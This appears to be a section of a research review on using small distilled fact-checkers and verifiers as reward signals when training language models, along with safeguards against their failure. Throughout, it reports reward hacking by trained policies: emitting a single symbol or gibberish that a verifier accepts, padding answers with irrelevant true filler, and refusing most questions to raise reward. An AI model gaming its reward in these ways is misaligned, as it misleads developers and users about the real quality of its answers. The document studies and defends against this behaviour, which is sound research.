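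Programs that compare answers by fixed rules accepted almost no wrong answers, but they rejected about 14% of correct ones, often because the format differed. For example, a program may not recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. Huang and colleagues therefore sent every answer that the rules rejected to a small language model to check again. They made one such model, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's.

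They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against different verifiers, with no penalty for diverging from the starting model. As an independent check, GPT-4o judged a sample of the policy's answers at regular intervals. Its judgements had agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that were accepted. Both come from a fixed test on answers the rules had rejected. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition.

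| Second verifier | Precision | Recall | Did the policy exploit it? | Policy's AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | – | – | No | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | No | 20.4 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.73 | 0.62 | Yes | 17.8 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | No | 21.7 |

Fine-tuning improved the verifier on the fixed test but made it worse as a source of reward in training. After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward from R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of its answers fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted. The policy's accuracy on mathematics problems then collapsed. The AIME score in the table comes from the best point of the run, before the collapse.

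The same thing happened on a second set of mathematics problems and on general science questions. On a graduate-level science test, the policy started at 36.4. Training with rules alone raised this to 41.4, but the best score with the fine-tuned verifier was 35.9.

Higher accuracy did not always make a verifier easier to exploit. xVerify-3B was also trained for the task and was more accurate than R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, yet its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout the run. Another accurate trained verifier, general-verifier, raised the science score to 45.0. The evidence that fine-tuning is harmful thus comes from a single verifier, although the effect appeared in three settings. Surveying the field in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that accuracy on a fixed test may not predict how well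 a reward model works in training.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the form of the output explains the difference. xVerify gives its verdict directly, while R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B writes out its reasoning first, and misleading input can steer that reasoning. In a separate test with deceptive answers to 471 problems, six common types of deception fooled xVerify-3B at most 1.1% of the time and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B between 11% and 35% of the time.

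Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B from a model that was also easy to fool in this test, at rates of 5% to 26%, but the policy never exploited that model. They suspect the policy was too weak to learn how. A training run without visible problems may therefore mean only that the policy has not yet found a weakness, which a more capable policy or a longer run might find.

Parts of this result should carry over to fact-checking. Correct answers earned the full reward in these experiments, but many of the problems were hard, and a single symbol was easier to produce than a correct solution. When a policy trained to be factual lacks the knowledge to answer a question, an answer that the checker wrongly accepts can likewise be easier to produce than a correct one.

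The exact exploits are less likely to carry over to fact-checking. A string of symbols contains no claims to extract and check, and developers would quickly notice such answers. Fact-checking also has no known correct answer to compare with, so a checker's mistakes are more likely to involve fluent, plausible text, where they are harder to spot.

It is also uncertain whether small fact-checkers that give a direct verdict would be as resistant as xVerify. The original MiniCheck models also answer directly, but empty phrases still raised MiniCheck's scores.

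## Cheap checkers as rewards in reinforcement learning

Long factual answers have no known solution to compare with, so a policy that learns to write them needs a fact-checker as its reward. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues published a method that uses VeriScore for this. Their version of VeriScore was faster than the original, but it was still a full search-augmented pipeline, not a distilled student. Their results mainly concern how an answer can fall short of being good even when all its claims are supported.

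### Precision, detail and relevance

For an answer with T claims, S of them supported, the reward is

S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × W

The term S/(T + 1) is close to factual precision, and the logarithm rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. The weight λ sets how much detail counts, and μ sets how much relevance counts. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

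Rewarding precision alone encourages a policy to make few claims. The 1 added to the denominator to prevent division by zero already weakens this incentive, because a response with one supported claim out of one scores 0.50, while a response with 50 out of 50 scores 0.98.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. For the last column, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's.

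| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

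Training on precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30, so the answers did not lose detail, but they became less relevant. Adding the detail term improved both of VeriScore's measures further, but the answers did even worse when GPT-4o judged them. Chen and colleagues found that the model was adding general statements that were correct but irrelevant. Choosing a version by VeriScore alone would therefore have selected the one with the least helpful answers.

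The main model is rewarded for precision and relevance but not for detail. Compared with the starting model, its precision is 23.1 points higher, its answers contain 23% more supported facts, and GPT-4o slightly prefers them.

Reinforcement learning produced only part of this gain. Chen and colleagues first trained the model to imitate its own most precise answers, which raised precision to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims to 17.5. They also tried an offline method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers collected in advance. It reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. This comparison isn't quite fair to the offline method, because Chen and colleagues chose its pairs for precision alone. When they used reinforcement learning on precision alone, GPT-4o preferred the model's answers 43.5% of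 the time.

The final evaluation was partly independent of the reward. It used the original VeriScore, which has its own smaller models, instead of the 70-billion-parameter model that gave the verdicts in training. GPT-4o judged relevance instead of the 8-billion-parameter model used in training. The policy had therefore not learned only the quirks of one verdict model. But both versions of VeriScore extract claims in the same way and rely on Google's search results, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody checked the answers by hand.

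### An attempt to reproduce the gains

In October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reported the first independent attempt to reproduce this method and four others. Two of the others, FLAME and FactAlign, learn offline from answers that a fact-checking pipeline has scored. The remaining two, KnowRL and FAITH, use reinforcement learning on short questions with known answers. The paper did not reproduce the published results of any of the five methods in full.

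The team then trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored their long answers with VeriScore. They also had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt, and recalculated precision counting only relevant, supported claims as successes.

| Method | Biographies, precision | Relevant claims only | General questions, precision | Relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
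| Starting model | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

No method was significantly better than the starting model overall. FAITH's precision on biographies is an artefact of answers that contain 0.4 supported claims on average. Chen and colleagues' method significantly improved F1@K on biographies, by 1.7 points with irrelevant claims removed, but the gain was no longer significant when the team raised K, the number of supported claims that counts as full recall, from 20 to 23.

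This is weak evidence against Chen and colleagues' method, because the team had the resources for only about a tenth of the published training. They ran 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The policy evidently learned little from the reward, whether helpful or harmful. The average reward hardly moved, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. In a comparison modelled on the original experiment, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, while the published gains were about 20 points on each. The team also trained each method only once, on a single 8-billion-parameter model.

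Most of the changes they did see came from the supervised training that preceded reinforcement learning. The starting model answered 41.6% of questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy was 23.6% after the supervised stage of Chen and colleagues' method and 23.1% after reinforcement learning.

### What filler claims earn

The reproduction is more informative about the reward itself. If an answer makes ten claims and eight are supported, the precision term is 8/11, or 0.73. If the policy adds ten supported filler claims, 18 of the 20 claims are supported and the term rises to 18/21, or 0.86. A perfect checker would give the same reward, because the filler is true.

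The relevance term is too small to prevent this. With a weight of 0.1, the shorter answer would score 0.83 if the judge preferred it, which is still less than 0.86. The term works better when the original answer is accurate. An answer with 19 of 20 claims supported scores 0.90, and ten filler claims raise that to only 0.94, so the relevance bonus is larger than the gain from padding. Filler therefore raises the reward most on subjects where the policy is least accurate.

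The examples in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* fit this pattern. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer received 0.93 from the precision term, a score that requires at least 13 claims, with all or nearly all of them supported. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. If it had attempted a real biography and got three of 12 claims right, it would have scored 0.23. An answer that only admits ignorance contains no claims and scores zero. These examples come from a run without the relevance term, but adding 0.1 to the score for only admitting ignorance would not have changed the order.

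Filler claims appeared in 36% of the biographies written by the model trained with this reward. The paper describes this as reward hacking, but 36% was the lowest rate among the methods that wrote long answers, and the highest was about 46%. The starting model also wrote filler. Removing irrelevant claims lowered its number of supported claims by 1.4 per biography, from 12.0 to 10.6, and lowered the trained model's by 1.1. On general questions, the number fell by 4.0 for the starting model and 4.4 for the trained one. The short run therefore shows that the reward favours filler, but is weak evidence that training increased it. Chen and colleagues' own runs without the relevance term are better evidence of an increase, because in those runs the policy added general statements and GPT-4o's approval fell.

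Among the methods that produced long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions. These figures are upper bounds because the language model that judged relevance also removed many relevant claims. When two of the researchers audited its judgments, they found that 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. If the 55% rate held for all the removed claims, the true drops would be roughly half as large.

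### Refusals and one-word answers

KnowRL and FAITH show other ways to score well without giving good answers. KnowRL's checker is not distilled. A large model compares the answer with the known one, and a FACTSCORE-style check compares the policy's reasoning with Wikipedia. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one −1, and a refusal 1. If the policy has a probability p of being right, the average reward for trying is

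2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This is less than 1 whenever p is below two thirds, so the policy then gets more reward by refusing. On hard questions, that means refusing almost always. The team tested KnowRL's published model on 500 questions from SimpleQA and confirmed its reported improvement, with accuracy rising from 2.0% to 5.7%. But this accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, and refusals had increased from 10% to 93% of all questions. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

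Refusing isn't always a fault, and here the number of wrong answers also fell, from about 440 to 33. But a measure that ignores refusals can't show whether that drop justified the refusals.

FAITH uses a trained reward model that accepts an answer if it contains the known answer or is part of it. In the reproduction, the average length of biographies fell from 274 words to three. This happened during supervised training on short answers, so the reward was probably not the main cause. The reinforcement learning that followed did not reverse it.

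### Probes that copy Gemini's verdicts

The most detailed report of training with a distilled checker is *Features as Rewards*, published in February 2026 by a team at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. The team distilled Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search into probes that read the internal activations of Gemma 3 12B, which was also the initial policy.

The team had Gemma write about 77,000 long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini picked out nearly five million specific claims, such as names, dates and citations, and searched twice for evidence on each. It labelled 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported. It left the rest undecided, including claims on which the two searches led to different verdicts. The team used these data to train one probe to locate claims in a text and another to estimate the probability that a claim was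 wrong.

When the second probe flags a claim, the policy gets the claim again in a separate prompt and writes a short continuation that keeps, corrects or retracts it. Before reinforcement learning, Gemini graded about 660,000 of Gemma's corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right thing. The team trained two more probes to predict these grades and used their scores as the main part of the reward. Gemma also rated whether the continuation was readable and on topic. Because retracting is much easier than correcting, the team adjusted the reward during training to keep the mix at about 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

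This reward depends on how well the policy repairs a particular claim, so padding the answer with other true statements does not raise it.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. The team estimates that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. The lower figure excludes the cost of the labels that Gemini had already produced for the probes. That cost is fixed, so the saving grows if developers reuse the probes in further runs.

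After training, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The total has three parts:

- 10 points came from the policy making fewer errors in its ordinary writing.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections and retractions into the answer as the policy wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from the errors that those corrections and retractions resolved directly.

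In the training data, the original model made about 15 unsupported claims per answer. The system would remove nearly nine of these: one or two through better writing, about five through the effect on later text, and two through direct repair.

Much of this reduction does not depend on reinforcement learning. With the probes and inserted corrections, the original model achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained policy reached without inserted corrections. Reaching 58% also required the policy to write 32 versions of each correction, and the probes helped choose the best one. The 10% is therefore the clearest effect of training on the policy alone.

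The trained policy made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original model (63.4 versus 63.6), so that improvement did not come from saying less. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time, so overall answer quality had not noticeably changed. With corrections inserted, the number of claims fell to 59.1, and the model occasionally produced incoherent text after repeated or severe corrections.

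The probe that flags wrong claims had an AUC of 0.94 in validation. In use, 85% of the claims it flagged were wrong (its precision), and the system caught 56% of all wrong claims (its recall). These two figures can't be compared directly with the AUC because they depend on the threshold for flagging a claim, here 0.7, and AUC does not. Precision also depends on the share of claims that are wrong.

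A probe can have all three values at once. If the scores of correct and wrong claims follow normal distributions with the same spread and the AUC is 0.94, a threshold that catches 56% of the wrong claims would flag about 2% of the correct ones. Among 100 claims with 25 wrong, the probe would catch 14 and falsely flag one or two, for a precision of about 90%. The conditions also changed between the two tests. In validation, the probe read the original model's activations on claims located by Gemini. In use, it read the trained policy's activations on claims located by the other probe, so a claim that the other probe missed also lowered recall. The figures do not show how much accuracy, if any, the probe lost because of training.

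When the system caught an error, it corrected the error 22% of the time, properly retracted it 36% of the time, and failed to do either 42% of the time.

The team trained the policy against the student probes, then had Gemini, the teacher, judge its answers directly. Gemini found fewer errors, which suggests that the policy had not merely learned to exploit the probes' mistakes. The team attributes this partly to running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, and warns that longer training might still produce a policy that evades them.

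The evaluation used the same Gemini model, prompts and search tools that had labelled the training data, so how far Gemini's verdicts differ from the truth remains largely untested. If Gemini wrongly rejects a certain kind of true claim, the probes learn to flag such claims, the policy learns to retract them, and the evaluation counts each retraction as an improvement. The team audited the labels by hand, but the 58% figure is based on Gemini's verdicts.

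### A reward model without search

Li and colleagues distilled a checker that needs no documents during reinforcement learning. They had Qwen2.5-14B answer each training question eight times and extracted the claims. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then judged each claim against ten Wikipedia passages. A second copy of Qwen2.5-14B was trained to predict the verdict from the claim alone. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, it was right 83% of the time. The same model without this training reached 81% when given a few examples, so the trained checker relied mostly on facts the model had stored before the distillation.

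It also never trained on the hardest cases, because Li and colleagues left out the claims that the Wikipedia passages neither supported nor contradicted. These undecided claims were about 17% of the total, while about 4% contradicted Wikipedia. VeriScore counts undecided claims as unsupported, and they make up about four fifths of the claims that Wikipedia did not support.

The truthfulness reward is the student's average score for an answer's claims. As with precision, a policy can raise it by omitting doubtful facts or adding safe ones. Li and colleagues therefore combined it with a checklist for each question, made from supported claims in the starting model's answers. The policy gets a higher reward for covering the items on the list and for not contradicting them. Answers longer than 850 tokens incur a penalty, which limits padding.

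The table compares policies that all started from Qwen2.5-14B. The first three result columns show precision and recall, in percent, on biographies and on LongWiki, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The last two show how often GPT-4.1 preferred each policy's answers to the starting model's on LongFact and on the difficult Factory questions.

| Reward | Biographies, precision | LongWiki, precision | LongWiki, recall | Preferred, LongFact | Preferred, Factory |
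|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8 | 43.5 | 66.1 | – | – |
| FACTSCORE pipeline | 54.8 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 54.7 | 35.9 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 72.4 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 15.3 |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 42.4 | 67.8 | 95.0 | 81.5 |
| Truthfulness and checklist | 61.2 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 94.6 | 65.5 |

When the distilled checker was the only reward, the policy was the most precise but gave the least useful answers. Precision on LongWiki rose by 29 points, but recall fell by the same amount, and on Factory GPT-4.1 preferred the starting model's answers about 85% of the time. Adding the checklist reversed most of these losses but gave up about half the gain in precision. As with Chen and colleagues' reward, the problem was that an answer can make well-supported claims and still be poor. A more accurate student would not have solved this.

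Comparing the rows for the FACTSCORE pipeline and for truthfulness alone comes close to testing a small checker against a full one. In these results, the small checker was no worse as a reward for precision and may have been much better. But the policies also differ in how much they output, and it is easier to be precise with less output. The evaluation was also not neutral, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the precision of the final answers and the student had learned to predict that model's verdicts. If the student had picked up the larger model's mistakes, those mistakes would have improved its results.

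### Does agreement with a large judge predict a good policy?

Developers usually choose a small checker by how closely it agrees with a large one. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this agreement is a good basis for choosing a reward. Their judges decide whether an answer to a science question meets a written criterion, such as explaining that fusion releases energy by converting mass. Unlike fact-checking, this involves no search and no separate claims, but the small judges are distilled in a similar way.

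Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label answers against each criterion, then trained linear probes on Qwen3 models of four sizes to predict those labels. For comparison, they also prompted the largest Qwen3 model to write its verdicts without further training. They then trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy separately with each judge as the reward. GPT-4o scored the resulting policies from 0 to 1, and the untrained policy scored 0.232.

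| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro F1) | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 83.5 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 85.1 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 86.4 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 60.9 | 0.594 |

A judge's agreement with GPT-4o did not predict the quality of the policy trained with it. The 8-billion-parameter probe had the highest agreement but produced the worst policy, while the written verdicts had the lowest agreement and produced the second-best. All five judges still improved the policy greatly, so a distilled judge can be a useful reward.

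Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many answers nearly the same high score. The training method compares four answers to each question. If their true scores are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 but the probe gives all of them about 0.98, the policy has little to learn from. A test of agreement doesn't detect this problem because it only measures whether each verdict falls on the right side of a threshold.

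The ranking is tentative. Each judge trained only one policy, so chance could account for some of the differences. Xie and colleagues also fitted the reward probes separately from those in the agreement test, using 500 labelled answers instead of 2,400. Agreement on a fixed set of answers may also differ from agreement on the answers that training favours, as the selection formula implies.

GPT-4o provided both the training labels and the final scores, so the scores mostly measure how well the policy satisfies the teacher. The best policy has some independent support from a blind comparison by members of the research team, in which its answers beat the untrained policy's on 72 of 100 questions. The team did not compare it with the policies trained on other judges.

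Using the 1.7-billion-parameter probe instead of written verdicts cut the computation time for judging answers from 25 hours to 2.3 hours, but it shortened the whole run only from just over eleven hours to just under nine. The reduction was smaller because judging ran in parallel, and because generating answers and updating the policy's parameters took time with either method.

### Student against teacher

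None of these studies trains one policy with a distilled fact-checker as the reward and another with that checker's teacher, then has people or an unrelated checker judge both. The Goodfire team only estimated what training with Gemini would have cost, and Xie and colleagues did not use GPT-4o as a reward. Li and colleagues came closest to this comparison, but the model that labelled their student's data also graded the results.

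Without such a comparison, it is unclear how much accuracy a policy loses, if any, when a student replaces its teacher as the reward. Using the teacher need not take an impractical amount of compute. Chen and colleagues have already trained a policy with VeriScore as the reward, and VeriFastScore is a distilled version of VeriScore, although its developers consider it too slow for reinforcement learning. A fair test would start both policies from the same model and train them on the same questions for the same number of steps. It would need to measure relevance and completeness as well as precision.

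## Ways to keep a small checker reliable during training

When it is impractical for the teacher to check every claim, it can still check some. Most safeguards use these extra teacher verdicts to bring the student's verdicts closer to the teacher's. Fewer address the teacher's own mistakes, or answers that are fully supported but unhelpful.

### Sending uncertain cases to the teacher

In the simplest arrangement, the student judges the cases where its uncertainty is low and passes the rest to the teacher. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested this with a reward model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Their 8-billion-parameter model also estimated how far each pair of answers was from its training data, and DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, judged the pairs whose distance exceeded a threshold. The table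 gives accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs.

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Sending the most uncertain pairs | Sending random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| 9% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| 24% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 |

Sending 9% of the pairs achieved 38% of the possible gain, compared with 4% for random pairs. On a harder benchmark, where the small model was right only 68% of the time, sending 11% achieved 18% of the possible gain. Many of its mistakes there were evidently on pairs it was sure about. Xu and colleagues also trained policies with this arrangement, which did slightly better than policies trained with random routing or no routing.

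If only the claims the student is unsure about go to the teacher, an unsupported claim that the student scores at 0.98 never reaches the teacher. Training makes the problem worse, because the policy loses the reward for claims the teacher rejects but keeps it for those the student confidently accepts. The share of cases sent to the teacher could even fall as the policy learns to exploit the student. Measuring distance from the training data helps with strange outputs that score near 1, but not with fluent false claims that resemble the training data.

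Also sending the teacher a random sample of the student's confident verdicts would reveal the problem but hardly reduce it. If the teacher checks 1% of them, a pattern that the student always accepts still earns 99% of its reward. To reduce the problem, the developer has to retrain the student on the teacher's verdicts.

*Features as Rewards* proposes using a more expensive verifier when its probes are unsure, but doesn't test it. At the costs reported there for 300 training steps, sending 5% of the checks to the teacher would bring the total to

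$3,818 + 0.05 × $344,064 ≈ $21,000

or about 6% of the cost of using the teacher throughout. Uncertain cases may cost more than average. In Xu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 took between 3% and 70% longer on uncertain pairs than on the same number of random ones. Even if each of these checks cost 70% more, the total would be about $33,000, which is still less than a tenth of the full cost.

### Relabelling what the policy writes

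The teacher can label a sample of the policy's latest outputs instead of correcting single verdicts, and the developer can retrain the student on that sample before training continues. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this with reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters. In each round, a much larger reward model labelled answers to 1,000 prompts in place of human judges.

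Policies that had moved far from the starting model got negative scores from the large model after the first round, but positive scores at the same distance after four rounds. The gains levelled off after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained. Keeping the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit a reward model, even when the next reward model was better.

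The choice of outputs to label also matters. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that writes clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments. A small judge scored the notes for completeness but gave credit for vital signs even if the model had invented them. GPT-5.6 Terra rated eight notes, and a related model used the ratings to rewrite the judge's instructions. A fresh copy of the note-writing model then trained against the repaired judge. The table compares three ways of choosing the eight notes.

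| Source of the eight notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs after training |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 29 of 192 |
| Model trained against the unrepaired judge | 1 of 192 |
| The same trained model, favouring its rarer outputs | 4 of 192 |

Notes from the starting model seldom contained the error, so labelling them did little to repair the judge. With twice as much training, 19.8% of the notes had three or more invented vital signs when the judge was repaired this way. The figure was 1.0% with the method in the last row, which Dandapanthula and colleagues call envelope sampling.

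A developer can therefore train a trial policy against the student, have the teacher label what that policy writes, retrain the student on those labels, and restart policy training from the original model. In the earlier example, the pattern found once in 100,000 outputs would appear in about 18 of every 100 outputs from the trial policy.

However, a trial policy may exploit only the student's worst weakness. In a simulation by Dandapanthula and colleagues, the judge overrated four kinds of bad output by different amounts. The trained model concentrated on the most overrated kind, so using its outputs to repair the judge fixed only that error. Envelope sampling found the other three because it favours outputs that the trained model still rarely produces. Further rounds of ordinary relabelling would probably expose those three one at a time.

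In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrain the reward model without new labels. They reuse its old examples, giving more weight to those that resemble what the policy now writes. They report a more accurate reward model and a better policy, but reweighting can't reveal a mistake that appears in none of the old examples.

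Relabelling makes the student's judgments more like its teacher's, including the wrong ones. In the main clinical experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra both supplied the labels and graded the final notes, so any errors it passed on would not show up in the results.

### Training the checker against a generator of errors

Another approach is to train a second model to write errors that are hard for the checker to catch. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, July 2026) does this, starting with two copies of the same small model. One copy, the detector, is the checker and first learns from human-labelled examples. The other, the generator, gets a question with relevant documents and writes a plausible answer that the documents don't support.

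The detector judges each of these answers ten times, with some randomness. If it catches the error in a share s of the attempts, the generator's reward is

1 − s if s is above 0, and 0 if s is 0

The generator gets a reward of 0.7 for an error that the detector catches three times in ten, and no reward for one it catches every time. The generator learns from these rewards and then writes new examples. The detector trains on those examples, mixed with supported answers, and the cycle repeats.

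The easiest way to fool the detector is to write a correct answer. To earn a reward, an answer must therefore either leave out the known correct answer or mention a name that appears in neither the question nor the documents. Trivial answers and refusals earn −1. Yang and colleagues checked ten answers by hand for each version of these rules. With all the rules, nine of the ten contained a real error. Without the first rule none did, although the generator's average reward was a perfect 1.0. (The published formula can't give more than 0.9, so this test presumably scored answers differently.)

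A detector with 4 billion parameters was tested on the cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact. For comparison, another was trained with a generator that stayed the same throughout. The scores are macro F1.

| Generator | Before self-play | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from the detector | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Stays the same | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

The unchanging generator was almost as useful in the first round, but further training on its examples seriously harmed the detector. On RAGTruth, a 7-billion-parameter detector that reasons before answering improved from an F1 of 72.9 after the first round to 74.3 after the third, close to GPT-4o's 74.5. A simpler version that doesn't write out its reasoning reached 78.9 from human labels alone, and one round of self-play raised that to 80.5, a smaller gain than the human labels had produced.

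The detector learns from labels produced with an answer key and simple rules, so it doesn't inherit a large teacher model's mistakes. This can bring its verdicts closer to what the evidence supports, to the extent that the rules are correct.

The method has an important weakness if the detector is used as a reward, because the detector never trains on errors it misses all ten times. The generator gets no reward for these errors, and the detector trains only on examples with a positive reward. This rule removes answers that are too hard to learn from, but it also removes confident false accepts, which a policy would exploit first. The penalty for trivial answers similarly keeps content-free phrases out of the training data. Yang and colleagues did not use their detector to train a separate policy, so it is unknown whether self-play makes a checker harder to exploit.

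### Taking the lowest of several scores

With several checkers, a developer can use the lowest score as the reward, so that a faulty claim has to pass all of them. Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of unsupported claims and reject 10% of supported ones, and their errors are independent. Both would accept only 1% of unsupported claims, but also only 81% of supported ones. Because the extra false rejections lower the average reward for supported claims, training would more strongly favor any unsupported claims that both checkers still accept. In practice, checkers share many mistakes, so the benefit is smaller.

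Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, tested the lowest score with probes unrelated to fact-checking. They trained a model to write moderately difficult programming puzzles, meaning ones that another model, the solver, could solve in one to three of eight attempts. Running the solver is slow, so they used a probe to predict whether a puzzle would be in that range. The table shows the share of puzzles that were actually in the range and the share that were on the most common topic.

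| Reward | In range, 7B solver | Top topic | In range, 3B solver | Top topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.3% | 29% | 10.1% | 32% |
| One probe | 12.6% | 67% | 20.0% | 74% |
| Lower score of two probes | 9.8% | 54% | 17.3% | 69% |
| Lower score of the first probe and one trained on its mistakes | – | – | 15.3% | 32% |

With a single probe, the model wrote more puzzles in the right range but concentrated on one topic. Adding a second ordinary probe reduced this concentration somewhat with the larger solver, but the reduction with the smaller solver was within the margin of error.

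The last row is more promising, although it comes from a single run. The second probe learned from puzzles the first had wrongly rated suitable and from other puzzles on the overused topic. Variety returned to about its original level, and half the gain in suitable puzzles remained. The second probe failed when used alone, with only 1.8% of the puzzles in range. For fact-checking, the equivalent would be to pair the student with a second checker trained on the student's known false accepts. Both checkers would still share any mistakes in the teacher's labels.

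Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi also tried taking the lowest score from the reward models of successive rounds. With the larger reward models, this worked almost as well as pooling all the labels. Averaging the scores worked no better than using the newest model alone.

### Running a probe on a frozen copy

If a probe reads the policy's own activations, training can change those activations without improving the text, for example by weakening the signal that accompanies a guessed date. A separate text checker doesn't have this weakness. *Features as Rewards* and the puzzle experiments therefore ran the probe on a frozen copy of a model as it read the policy's text, so the reward depended only on what the policy wrote. This prevents one way for the student to drift from its teacher, but it requires running a second model.

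After training, *Features as Rewards* used the probes to choose among 32 versions of each correction, once with activations from the frozen copy and once with the trained policy's own. The success rates were almost the same, so the policy's activations had apparently not drifted far in that run. A policy can still learn to produce text that misleads the frozen copy. Wolf, Watts and colleagues used a frozen copy throughout training, and their model still concentrated its puzzles on one topic.

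### Adding relevance and length terms

None of these measures penalizes filler claims, because filler is true. The reward needs separate terms for relevance and length, which narrow the gap between a supported answer and a good one. Chen and colleagues added a small bonus for relevance, but enough filler could outweigh it. *Features as Rewards* multiplies the terms instead:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

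If the judge gives an off-topic correction 0 for relevance, the correction earns no reward, however high its probe score. The original Gemma model makes these relevance judgements, so a policy could learn to exploit them too.

A developer can also leave irrelevant claims out of the precision score, so that adding filler doesn't raise it. But the model that judged relevance in the reproduction study also removed many relevant claims, and a reward based on its judgements would discourage useful detail. A length penalty, such as the one Li and colleagues used, is harder to exploit, but it also penalizes long answers to questions that need them.

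### Auditing accepted outputs

A policy may find a weakness despite all these precautions, so developers also need to check what it writes. Suppose they choose 300 outputs at random from those the student accepted, and the teacher accepts all 300. If the teacher would reject a share p of all accepted outputs, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 0.0099. The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the teacher would reject less than about 1% of the accepted outputs. To lower this limit to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 outputs without a rejection.

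If an audit samples single claims, each should come from a different answer, because claims in the same answer often share an error. The audit's result applies only to the policy at that point in training. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the policy began to exploit its verifier after about 450 steps, so an audit at step 300 could have found no exploitation.

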